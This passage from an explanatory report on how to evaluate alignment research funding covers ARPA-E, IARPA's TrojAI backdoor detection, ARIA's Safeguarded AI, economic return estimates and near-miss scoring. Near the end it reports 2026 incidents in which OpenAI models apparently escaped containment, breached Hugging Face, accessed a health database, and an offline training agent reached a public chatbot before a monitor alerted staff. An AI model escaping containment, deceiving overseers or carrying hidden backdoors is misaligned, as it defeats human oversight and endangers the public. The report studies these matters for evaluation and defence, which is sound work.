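ARPA-E's awards were larger than the Office of Science's and lasted slightly longer. When Goldstein adjusted for size, length, type of recipient and year, ARPA-E and the Office of Science published at the same rate. ARPA-E still published more than EERE and patented more than either office.

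The comparison is useful because ARPA-E, EERE and the Office of Science all fund energy research, but their missions differ. The Office of Science funds basic research, which should produce fewer patents, so ARPA-E's lead over EERE is more informative than its lead over the Office of Science. Patents are also only a proxy for better energy technology. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told the committee that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at such an agency. The committee used metrics anyway, because any evaluation needs some, but stressed that they measured only intermediate results.

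Established companies did worse than universities and start-ups on patents, publications and follow-on funding. The committee doubted that this meant their projects had failed, because such companies can keep results as trade secrets and pay for commercialization themselves. An evaluator comparing alignment research at an AI company with research at a university could likewise mistake low scores on these measures for failure.

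The committee concluded that ARPA-E showed no signs of failing. It also warned that evaluators can't draw strong conclusions so early unless an agency is doing very badly. It advised ARPA-E to track performers for at least ten years after their funding ended, and to set up the tracking system quickly because doing so would become harder with time.

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010 and compared them with rejected ARPA-E applicants, start-ups funded by a related government program, and other clean technology start-ups. The ARPA-E companies patented more than any of these groups, and at twice the rate of similar firms, according to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Goldstein worked.

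The business results were less favorable. Goldstein and colleagues found that ARPA-E's companies did better than rejected applicants but detected no significant difference from other clean technology start-ups. They inferred that ARPA-E hadn't fully solved the "valley of death", the period in which a new company has a working technology but can't raise the money to bring it to market.

Several comparison groups are better than one because each has a different weakness. The rejected applicants may have been weaker from the start, as with NSF's rejected proposals. The other start-ups avoid this problem, but they may have worked on technologies that were easier to sell. ARPA-E's 25 companies are also a small sample. If 30% of similar start-ups succeeded, about 48% of ARPA-E's would have to succeed for the difference to be clearly more than chance. The business results therefore rule out a very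 large benefit, but not a moderate one.

### Two studies that looked back over different periods

Which research gets credit can depend on how far back an evaluator looks. In the Defense Department's Project Hindsight in the 1960s, analysts traced 20 weapons systems back to about 700 earlier advances. They classified 91% of these as technology and 9% as science, and attributed 0.3% to research without a practical aim.

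The National Science Foundation then commissioned a study called TRACES. Its analysts traced five innovations, including the videotape recorder and the contraceptive pill, back to about 340 key events. They attributed about 70% of the events to research without a practical aim.

Hindsight and TRACES disagree mainly because Hindsight looked back about 20 years and TRACES about 50. In TRACES, much of the basic research came 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so most of it would have fallen outside Hindsight's window. The two teams also studied different kinds of innovation and defined an advance differently. Each result suited the agency that paid for the study.

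An evaluator tracing a company's safety tests back to their origins should use two time windows. A two-year window might lead only to the engineers who built the detector used in the tests, while a ten-year window might also include the researchers who first showed that a model's internal activity contains information about whether a statement is true. If the funder's preferred agenda gets much more credit in one window than in the other, the evaluator should report both results.

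### TrojAI's independent tests

IARPA's TrojAI program is the closest of these examples to alignment research. It began in 2020 to find *trojans*, or backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone has deliberately built into a model. A model with a trojan might read road signs correctly but misread a stop sign that has a small mark on it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) is the program's closing report.

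IARPA separated the people who built detectors from the people who tested them. Four performer teams, with members from companies and universities, built the detectors. The testers came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. In each round:

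1. The testers trained a set of models, some clean and some with trojans.
2. The performers submitted software that examined a model and estimated whether it contained a trojan.
3. The testers ran the software on models that the performers hadn't seen.
4. NIST published the results on a leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter.

The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered language tasks, object detection, reinforcement learning, malware detection and, from 2024, large language models. In 2022 IARPA extended the program and added a second goal of removing trojans without making the model less accurate. The testers held separate rounds for trojan removal in 2024.

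The performers found two main ways to detect trojans. One is to look for statistical anomalies in a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. This is fast but works much less well on large models. The other, *trigger inversion*, is to search for the input that sets off the hidden behavior. It was arguably more successful, but it takes far more computing power.

Reese and colleagues acknowledge that detectors that worked in one domain, such as images, often failed in another, and that nobody could remove a trojan and be certain the model was clean. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models and too expensive to run. The teams also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up from its training data without anyone planting them, which make it harder to tell a sabotaged model from a flawed one.

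These negative findings are more convincing because the performers did not choose their own test models. They are also useful to alignment researchers who look for hidden behavior in language models.

The leaderboard scores can still mislead, because trojans may be rarer in practice than in the test set. Suppose a detector catches 90% of models with trojans and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of the test models contain trojans, 90% of the flagged models have one. But if an agency checks 1,000 models and only 10 contain trojans, the detector would flag 9 of those 10 and 99 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged models would have a trojan. Evaluators should ask how common trojans are where people will use the detector, and recalculate this percentage.

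The closing report is weaker evidence about the program's wider impact. The performers, testers and government staff wrote it together, and all have an interest in the program's reputation. They write that TrojAI helped turn trojans from an academic curiosity into a recognized national security concern. But researchers had been publishing prominent work on trojans since 2017, and some of the most alarming work on language models came from outside the program. An independent evaluator would need to ask officials when they became concerned about trojans and why.

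Reese and colleagues also say that the program's datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, though they had hoped to involve outside researchers more than they did. An evaluator could check the claim about the datasets by counting how many papers from groups without IARPA funding used them.

### Safeguarded AI's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has borrowed much of the DARPA model, and its Safeguarded AI program is close to alignment research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the current goal as equipping AI-generated software, control systems and models with "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety". People could then use an AI system's work after checking it, without having to trust the system.

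According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan from early 2024 was to show that the most capable AI systems could bring economic benefits in business and in safety-critical settings. The program included work on tools for writing and checking guarantees (Technical Area 1) and on machine learning to make AI better at using those tools (Technical Area 2). In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped choosing teams for the second phase of Technical Area 2.

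In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the program director explained why. He had concluded that ARIA would more likely than not select no team, because he now expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's money. He based this on a trend across the last four or five leading models, including measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. He told ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked whether they should stop immediately.

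The case illustrates a program manager's freedom to change course. It also gives evaluators a rare record of a funder's counterfactual judgment, written down at the time. They can later check whether and when general-purpose models acquired those capabilities on their own. If they did, ARIA saved money that would have changed little, but if the models lagged, the decision delayed the program. A fair check would require ARIA to state which capabilities it expected and by what date.

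David Dalrymple has since handed over leadership of the program to Nora Ammann, previously its technical specialist. Under the updated plan of May 2026, the program concentrates on the tools and on applying them to cybersecurity. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also continues to accept applications through an open call and reviews them quarterly, but it expects to fund only a few projects this way and may make no awards in some rounds.

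An evaluator should use both the 2024 and 2026 plans and ask whether ARIA had a sound reason for each change, given what it knew at the time. Judging the program only by its 2024 goals would mean counting Technical Area 2 as a failure, while the 2026 goals alone would leave it out. The projects on Android and other widely used software have clearer potential users than the original plan did.

### What an alignment funder can copy

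Independent test sets are the easiest part of these programs to copy. To test lie detectors, a funder could pay a team that has no detector of its own to train 40 models, half of them with planted lies. That team would give ten models to the teams building detectors for practice and keep 30 hidden. Some of the hidden models should differ from the practice ones in size and subject, since TrojAI's detectors often failed in new domains. The teams building detectors would submit their code for testing rather than report their own scores. Each round would need new models, since teams could tune their detectors to the old ones (Goodhart's law).

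Thirty models are enough to show whether a method works at all, but not to rank similar teams. If a detector catches 12 of the 15 hidden models with planted lies, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%. Planted lies may also be easier to find than lies a model learns to tell in ordinary training. A good score is only an output, so the evaluator still has to find out whether any company used the detector.

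Recorded goals can be used just as well in alignment research. A funder can ask each group for one page of answers to Heilmeier's questions, date it, and file every later change with it. For older agendas, evaluators can find the original goals in grant proposals and early forum posts. Theorists may find the question about exams unreasonable, because they can't predict when they will prove a theorem. They can still name the question they hope to settle and say what would persuade them to abandon the approach, so that a proof that the approach can't work also counts as passing the exam.

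Alignment research has no real counterpart to the customer. When the Air Force wants a new radar, it can specify the range, test the radar and pay for it. No one specifies, tests and buys "a model that doesn't deceive people" in this way. AI companies are the most likely users of alignment research, but they also profit from releasing models quickly, so they may prefer a lie detector that rarely delays a release to one that catches more lies. The public would benefit most, but it has no testing staff and signs no contracts.

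A funder can create a partial substitute by asking model testers at two or three companies to write down, before a project starts, what result would lead them to adopt the detector. It could also ask an outside evaluator, such as a government institute, to set a stricter standard based on the harm to be prevented. A detector that meets only the companies' standard is useful to them but may not protect the public.

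This requirement would suit a detector better than basic theory, which may have no user for years. The National Academies committee found a similar problem at ARPA-E, where academic teams valued help with commercialization plans but established companies often didn't. It suggested making full plans optional while asking every team to describe possible uses if the technology worked. An alignment funder could ask theorists to name possible users without requiring them to recruit any.

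Fixed terms for program managers have mixed effects on evaluation, because a new manager has less reason to defend old projects but also knows less about them. The Potomac researchers recommended matching managers' terms to the length of their programs, improving handovers and keeping better records of transitions. For an alignment funder with only a few grantmakers, the simplest version is for each one to write a short report before leaving that lists every project they funded, including failures, with its outcome and whom to ask about it.

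## Estimating the economic return on research

The National Academies committee had too little data for a cost-benefit analysis of ARPA-E. Economists have attempted such analyses for other research since the 1950s, starting with agriculture, where the benefits are crops with a market price. Alignment research produces few benefits with a market price. The economic case for it is usually that a small reduction in the chance of an enormous loss justifies the cost.

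### Ratios, rates and spillovers

Money that arrives later is worth less than money now, because its owner could have invested it in the meantime. Economists therefore convert all costs and benefits to their *present value*. If a benefit of B arrives in t years and the yearly *discount rate* is r, its present value is B / (1 + r)^t. They mostly use these measures:

- The *benefit-cost ratio* is the present value of the benefits divided by the present value of the costs. Research with a ratio above 1 pays for itself.
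- The *internal rate of return* is the discount rate at which the two present values are equal.

Suppose we change the invented example so that Company B pays $2 million for the lie detector research and saves $3 million in testing costs three years later. At a 5% discount rate, the savings are worth $2.59 million today, so the benefit-cost ratio is 1.3. The internal rate of return is 14.5%. If the savings came after ten years instead, the benefit-cost ratio would be 0.92 and the internal rate of return would be 4.1%.

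A *spillover* is a benefit or cost to people other than those who paid for the research. If other companies copy the detector's free code and save another $9 million in the third year, the ratio is 5.2 for society as a whole but still 1.3 for Company B. The US Department of Agriculture's *Economic Returns to Public Agricultural Research* cites estimates that manufacturing innovations return about 50% a year to society and 25% to the companies that paid for them. Such gaps are the main economic argument for public funding of research.

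Spillovers can also be harmful. If RLHF sped up the development of dangerous systems, as Habryka argued, the return to OpenAI could exceed the return to society.

### Hybrid corn

The first formal estimate of the return on agricultural research was by Griliches (1958), in *Research Costs and Social Returns*. He studied hybrid corn, which farmers grow from seed that breeders produce by crossing selected lines. An estimate of this kind has four steps:

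1. Estimate how much more corn farmers harvest because of the new seed.
2. Value the extra corn, allowing for the fall in price that a larger harvest causes. Consumers gain from the lower price, and farmers may gain or lose.
3. Subtract what the new seed costs beyond the old.
4. Compare the result with the cost of the research, including failed attempts.

The benefits grew slowly because farmers adopted the seed gradually. *Zvi Griliches's Contributions to the Economics of Technology and Growth* (Diamond, 2004) reproduces Griliches's chart of the S-shaped adoption curves in different regions, which he explained largely by how profitable the seed was for farmers and seed companies. He counted both public and private research as costs. Analysts who count only public spending but credit it with the whole harvest gain will overstate its return.

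Griliches calculated an internal rate of return but distrusted it, because at that rate a dollar spent in 1910 was worth $2,300 in 1933. That is growth of about 40% a year, which nobody could have earned for 23 years on another investment. At 5%, the dollar would have grown to about $3. He preferred to value it using "a reasonable rate of return on some alternative social investment", as Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2017) recall in *Recalibrating the Reported Returns to Agricultural R&D*.

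Most later economists used the internal rate anyway. Of the 2,829 estimates that Rao and colleagues collected from 492 studies, 93% reported it. They converted 2,208 of these to a *modified* internal rate of return, which assumes that people can reinvest the benefits only at an ordinary discount rate:

modified rate = (1 + r) × (benefit-cost ratio)^(1/T) − 1

Here T is the number of years from the start of the research to the end of the period assessed. With r at 10% and T at 30 years, the median fell from 38% to 16.9%. The order of the projects also changed, and some of the 412 estimates with both measures moved by more than 200 places. A funder who ranks agendas by internal rate of return could therefore choose different ones from a funder who uses benefit-cost ratios.

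Hybrid corn was also a famous success, so its return can't represent agricultural research in general. It should be compared with the corn farmers would otherwise have bred by 1933, not with the corn of 1910. *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn*, a Monthly Review essay that calls economists' claims about the seed's purely social benefits "myths", points out that farmers were already improving their corn before 1910 by selecting the best ears.

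### How delay and shared credit change a health estimate

Health gains are not sold on a market, so analysts assign them a monetary value. The "What's it worth?" studies of UK medical research estimate the healthy years of life that new treatments added, multiply them by a value per year, and subtract the cost of the treatments. They attribute only part of this gain to UK research, because doctors rely on research from many countries. They also account for the delay between research and treatment, and add a separate estimate of wider gains to the economy.

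In this invented example, a country spends £100 million on heart research, and new treatments eventually give patients 100,000 extra healthy years. At £25,000 each, the middle of the range NICE uses, those years are worth £2.5 billion. The treatments cost £500 million, which leaves a net benefit of £2 billion. The table shows the internal rate of return if the whole benefit arrives at once.

| Share credited to national research | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 20 years |
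|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 14.9% | 9.7% | 7.2% |
| 40% | 23.1% | 14.9% | 11.0% |

The patients and treatments are the same in every cell, yet the highest rate is more than six times the lowest. Analysts can estimate the delay from the dates of the research that clinical guidelines cite. The share is harder to justify. Analysts can base it on citations in guidelines, but this gives a country no credit for training doctors who can use foreign research, and it may give too much credit for research that merely confirmed others' findings.

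For alignment research, the delay between the research and its benefits and each paper's share of the credit would both be guesses. The delay might be months for a testing tool and decades for a theory. If a company's safety tests draw on 40 papers from ten groups, there is no established way to divide the credit. Agricultural economists warn that knowledge can lose value, as when pests develop resistance to a pesticide. A detector may likewise stop working on new kinds of models, so an analyst shouldn't assume its benefits last forever.

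### A calculation for the whole economy

Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoided picking winners by including all research and development in the United States, failures as well as successes. They imagined that the country stopped this work for one year, then resumed exactly the same projects. It would save one year's spending, but would reach every later level of productivity a year late. The benefit-cost ratio is then:

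ratio = (g / r) / (x / y)

"A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation" (Jones and Summers, 2020) estimates the average return on research and development by crediting it with all growth in income per person, which is 1.8% a year. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent 1.8% gain is worth 0.018 / 0.05 = 36% of a year's GDP. Spending on research and development is 2.7% of GDP, and 36 / 2.7 = 13.3, so each dollar spent brings $13.30 in benefits on average. The paper then changes one assumption at a time.

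| Assumption | Benefit per dollar | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 | 67% |
| Discount rate of 7% | $9.50 | 67% |
| Benefits start after 10 years | $8.10 | 16% |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.90 | 11% |
| New technology works only with new equipment and buildings, whose cost also counts | $4.00 | 20% |

As the delay grows, the ratio stays well above 1, but the internal rate of return falls sharply. The calculation's biggest weakness is its assumption that growth would stop without research and development. Workers also improve production through experience, at no measured cost. If half of growth came from such sources, the $4 in the last row would fall to $2. However, Jones and Summers argue that GDP understates the benefits because it omits most gains in health and all gains in other countries.

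An average return calculated over all research spending doesn't show a funder what the next dollar will do. Because it is one number for the whole economy, it also can't show which field or agenda did well. It is even less useful for research on catastrophes, because GDP figures look the same whether researchers prevented a catastrophe that year or none was threatening.

A stronger design compares similar areas of research that received different amounts of money for reasons unrelated to their promise. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues did this for medical research funded by NIH, whose review rules sometimes gave one area more money than another of similar quality. They measured how many more patents companies obtained in the better-funded areas. This addresses the objection that funders favor areas that would have done well anyway. But patents are only a proxy for better health, and the result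 applies to areas near the funding cutoff, which may not resemble the rest.

An alignment funder can create a similar comparison on purpose. If reviewers can't rank 15 proposals against each other and the funder can afford ten, it can choose the ten at random and follow all 15 groups. Comparing the funded and unfunded groups would show what the money changed, for instance in papers or adopted tools, though with so few groups the funder could detect only a large difference.

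### The break-even probability

Research that lowers the chance of a large loss needs a different calculation. Let C be the cost of the research, L the value of the loss, and d the amount by which the research reduces the loss's probability. The expected benefit is d × L, so the research pays for itself if d × L is greater than C. Dividing by L gives the *break-even condition*:

d > C / L

Suppose a funder spends $50 million on a research agenda that might prevent a loss of $10 trillion. To break even in expectation, the agenda has to reduce the probability of the loss by 50 million / 10 trillion = 0.000005, or five in a million. If there is only a one in ten chance that anyone uses the result, using it has to reduce the probability by fifty in a million, or one in 20,000.

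A catastrophe could plausibly cost ten trillion dollars, since one estimate put the total cost of the Covid-19 pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. Shulman and Thornley use that estimate for a break-even calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth 0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year. Pandemics this bad have happened about once a century, a yearly chance of about 1%, so the reduction would remove a fifth of the risk. Alignment researchers have no similar record from which to estimate the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe.

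If the loss would occur in ten years, a 5% discount rate lowers its present value to $6.1 trillion and raises the threshold from fifty in a million to 81 in a million. The research may also increase the risk. Suppose it has a 10% chance of lowering the probability by 60 in a million and a 2% chance of raising it by 100 in a million, perhaps by making dangerous systems more profitable. The expected reduction is 0.1 × 60 − 0.02 × 100 = 4 in a million, which is less than the five in a million needed before discounting. Leaving out the possible increase would have given 6 in a million, which is above that threshold.

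### What governments should pay to prevent catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley applied standard US government methods to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the probability of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

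Since at least five in nine people would die in a catastrophe, the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies value a life using the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. At $7 million per life, the lowest of the Transportation Department's figures, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discounted this at 7% for ten years, to $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans alive today, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations are ignored. If the package reduced the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost at $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

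The least certain input is the 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit what we know, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar. But on their cautious assumptions, the package needs a reduction of 0.062 points to break even, so it would fall short if the true reduction were half what they assume.

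The result also doesn't establish that spending on AI is worth its cost, because the pandemic measures might account for most of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By their cautious figures, this spending would have to reduce the probability of a catastrophe by about 15 in a million to justify its cost. This is a much easier test, but nobody has measured whether such research meets it.

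### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones of Stanford (not Benjamin Jones, who worked with Summers) started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000).

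In Jones's model, people choose how much to consume and how much to spend on reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. The risk is 1% if they spend nothing. Spending has diminishing returns and can't lower the risk below 0.5%. Spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. Jones gives no weight to future generations and calculates that people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

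He then ran 10 million simulations with other values, such as an initial risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. The average best choice was 8.1% of GDP. In about two thirds of the runs it was at least 1%, and in 33.1% it was zero. Zero is best when:

e × T × W < 1

e is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and W is what people would pay to avoid all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, e × T × W = 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If spending were five times less effective, or if the initial risk were 0.1%, the best amount to spend would be zero.

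The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's value of life. Over ten years it costs about $134,000 per person, while the 0.33-percentage-point fall in risk is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch probably arises because the March 2025 version of the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats ten years of spending as a single unit. Counting all ten years divides the left side of the test by ten, to 0.3, which makes spending nothing the best choice in the baseline.

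The conclusion could still be right, because the test comes out above 1 again if the initial risk is more than about 3%. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though these estimates weren't specific to the next ten years. The model is most reliable as a guide to which inputs matter. If the risk is low and money does little to reduce it, heavy spending isn't justified. Jones told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact right number.

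Another model, from Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), suggests that society should pay at least 10% of consumption every year, indefinitely, even if the risk is about 1%. They assume that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, which makes the future at stake extraordinarily rich. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection to work like Jones's. Such work assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and does not examine its incentives to harm or help them.

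### Whether such sums justify almost anything

Nobody can measure a change of five in a million in the chance of a catastrophe, so a critic can object that almost any proposal passes the test, since its supporters can always claim an effect that small. If they also count the trillions of people who might live in the future, the estimated loss from a catastrophe becomes so large that even extremely small reductions in risk justify enormous costs.

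Shulman and Thornley accept much of this objection when it concerns future people. They reject the argument from future people as a basis for government policy because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, such as cuts to medical care and pensions. They instead count mainly the benefits to living citizens, valued as agencies already value safety. This limits how much spending can be justified. On their cautious figures, a measure that cost the United States $1 trillion and reduced the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would not be worth the expense, though a group of countries could split the cost.

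This reply limits the value of the loss but not the claims about probability, which can be checked by adding them up. A 2025 review of technical AI safety included about 800 pieces of work. If each had reduced the risk of catastrophe by fifty in a million, the total reduction would be 4 percentage points, four times Jones's initial risk of 1%. If the risk was 1%, the claims can't all be true, and a funder who believes a few of them has to believe that the rest of the work reduced the risk by much less on average.

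If most proposals pass the break-even test, it doesn't help funders divide a limited budget. They can instead compare proposals by the expected reduction in risk per million dollars. L is the same for every proposal aimed at the same catastrophe, so it cancels out of this comparison. Supporters still have to explain how their research would lower the risk, and reviewers can question each step.

### Why break-even sums can't show that research worked

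Suppose a funder gives two agendas $50 million each. One produces a detector that three companies use, and the other produces nothing that anyone uses. Both agendas break even at the same reduction of five in a million, because the threshold depends only on the cost and the loss, not on what the researchers did. A break-even calculation can support a decision to fund an agenda before the results exist, but it can't show afterward whether the agenda succeeded.

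The estimate of d is more useful to a later assessor if the funder has written it as a chain of separate probabilities. The invented funder might have reasoned as follows:

| Step | Estimate before funding |
|---|---|
| A company adopts the detector | 10% |
| One of its models would otherwise cause a $10 trillion loss through deception | 1% |
| The detector catches the deception when other tests miss it, and the company acts on it | 5% |
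| **Reduction in probability** | **50 in a million** |

This is ten times the threshold, but if the last two estimates are each ten times too high, the reduction is only 0.5 in a million and the agenda fails the test.

The assessor can replace the estimates with facts as they become known. If a company has adopted the detector, the 10% becomes 100% and the estimate rises to 500 in a million. If independent tests show that the detector catches little that other tests miss, the 5% should fall. The 1% will probably remain a guess, and determining whether the risk actually fell requires a different kind of evidence. If nobody has used the detector, the reduction so far is zero, whatever the estimated loss.

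## Judging research whose benefit is harm that did not happen

If alignment research succeeds, some accidents never happen, and nobody can count them. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurs doesn't help much either. By the *rule of three*, if an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n. The bound is the probability p at which n trials without the event would be 5% likely, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

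An assessor would need about 300 years without the event to show that its yearly risk is below 1%. Showing that research had lowered the risk would be even harder. The chance of a century without a catastrophe is 37% if the yearly risk is 1% and 61% if research has halved it, so such a century would be weak evidence that the research had worked.

The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, but years of AI development differ because companies replace their models within months. A trial can instead be a single test question. If testers ask a model 3,000 questions and get no dangerous answers, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 0.1% for questions of that kind. Analysts in medicine, nuclear power and aviation similarly estimate what they can't observe from events common enough to count.

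### Modeling the deaths that vaccines prevented

*Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) estimated that vaccination against 14 diseases has prevented 154 million deaths since 1974, when the World Health Organization began its global immunization program. The study compared the actual number of deaths with the number in a hypothetical world without those vaccinations.

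For some diseases, including tetanus, they combined the share of people vaccinated with the vaccine's efficacy to get the *effective coverage*, e. If D is the number of deaths that still occurred, the simplest version of the calculation is:

deaths averted = D × e / (1 − e)

Suppose a country has 1,000 tetanus deaths, 80% of people are vaccinated, and the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths among them. Vaccination then prevents 72% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred, or about 2,570. If the vaccine actually prevents only 80% of deaths among vaccinated people, the estimate falls by almost a third, to about 1,780.

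Measles needs a more complicated model, because vaccinated children also protect others by not passing on the virus. Shattock and colleagues simulated the spread of measles in 194 countries using two published models. Measles accounts for 93.7 million of the 154 million deaths averted, so the total depends heavily on those two models.

Shattock and colleagues also allowed for other improvements that were making infections less deadly, so they credited vaccination with 40% of the fall in infant mortality rather than all of it. A comparison for alignment research needs a similar allowance, since AI companies would fix some embarrassing failures without help from alignment researchers.

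The 154 million has no usable margin of error, because Shattock and colleagues couldn't carry the uncertainty through all the underlying models. Two earlier estimates for ten diseases include ranges. *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens* gives 37 million deaths averted in 98 countries from 2000 to 2019 (range 30 to 48 million). *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries* gives 50 million for vaccinations in the same years (range 41 to 62 million). The second figure covers more countries and counts each averted death in the year of vaccination, so it includes deaths that those vaccinations will prevent later. Before comparing such totals, an assessor has to check which deaths each one includes.

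WHO funded the 2024 study and planned to use it in advocacy for the program's 50th anniversary, according to the *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory committee*. The committee reviewed the methods, which is some protection against exaggeration, but it also belongs to WHO. The estimate measures the effect of vaccination programs and does not isolate the contribution of the research behind the vaccines. To assess that research, an analyst would have to estimate how much later the same vaccines would have arrived without it.

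An AI company could use the same formula for common failures. Suppose 3,000 dangerous medical answers still reach the users of Company B's chatbot each month. The lie detector checks 60% of conversations and stops half of the dangerous answers in them, so e is 0.3 and the detector averts about 1,290 dangerous answers a month. The company knows its traffic, but to measure efficacy it would need people to check a random sample of real conversations, because the detector may do much better on planted lies than on real ones.

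For catastrophes, D is zero, so the formula gives zero deaths averted however effective the protection is. A modeler could assume some rate of catastrophe in a world without alignment research, but the result would mostly reflect that assumption.

### Scoring near misses at nuclear power plants

Severe damage to a reactor core is too rare to count, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studies *precursor events*, near misses or partial failures that could have led to an accident. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the procedure:

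1. Plant operators have to report certain events to the NRC.
2. NRC staff screen out the reports that clearly matter little.
3. For the others, they usually calculate the probability that the event would have led to core damage. If a piece of equipment was out of service but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much this raised the probability while it lasted.
4. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. It is an "important" precursor from one in 10,000 and a "significant" one from one in 1,000.

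In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply, and its backup generators started. The NRC put the probability of core damage at four in a million. To illustrate with invented figures, if each of three generators had a 3% chance of failing and operators had a 15% chance of not restoring power in time, the probability would be 0.03³ × 0.15, or about four in a million. With one generator out for maintenance, it would be 0.03² × 0.15, or 135 in a million. This calculation assumes that the generators fail independently, so a flaw they all share would make the true probability higher.

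Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 165 reports in 2024. NRC staff analyzed 24 of them in detail and identified ten precursors, nine from the reports and one from an inspection. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the program began.

The number of events is a poor guide to risk, because two of the 74 events account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. A safety measure that prevented dozens of minor precursors could therefore matter less than one that prevented a single serious event.

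The NRC also uses the program to assess its own oversight. Hunter found no rising trend in precursors and took this as a sign that oversight remains effective. This is weak evidence, because the number of precursors might have stayed flat under different oversight, and the NRC is judging itself. Still, tracking precursors can reveal a problem long before a core melts. Hunter reports that backup generator failures produced 16 precursors in the past three years, which ties the record.

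### What a precursor analysis of AI incidents would need

Several AI incidents in 2026 were harmful in themselves, but an assessor can also treat them as precursors to something worse. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that since July, OpenAI models have escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and another has accessed an Australian health database.

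In another incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that should have been offline reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

To score this incident as the NRC would, an analyst would have to estimate the chance that the monitor would have missed the agent or that staff would have reacted too late, and the chance that the agent would then have done serious harm. A company can measure the monitor's reliability by staging escapes. If the monitor catches all 60 staged escapes, its miss rate for escapes of that kind is below about 5% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The chance of serious harm is much harder to estimate. The NRC has detailed models of how each plant can fail, but nobody has a comparable,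 tested model of how an AI agent's escape leads to catastrophe. For now, an analyst could sort incidents into a few broad levels of severity and list which safeguards failed and which held.

Such a list would also be evidence about the impact of research. If OpenAI's monitor used methods from AI control research, control researchers could claim to have contributed to the alert it raised after 15 minutes. An assessor would need the company's records to check whether the monitor used those methods. The alert would have been more useful if the run had stopped sooner, so the response time belongs in the assessment too.

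The number of reported incidents can't show whether AI is becoming safer, because companies use more agents every month and look harder for misbehavior after each scandal. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing what its newer models did during testing and has said it could find more incidents. An assessor should at least divide the number of incidents by the hours that agents worked, and compare only periods in which the company searched equally hard.

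### Scoring safety measures against past accidents

In the 30 months to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. The government and the industry then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years. Robert Matthews of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), who took part in this work, explained the method in AeroSafety World (2007).

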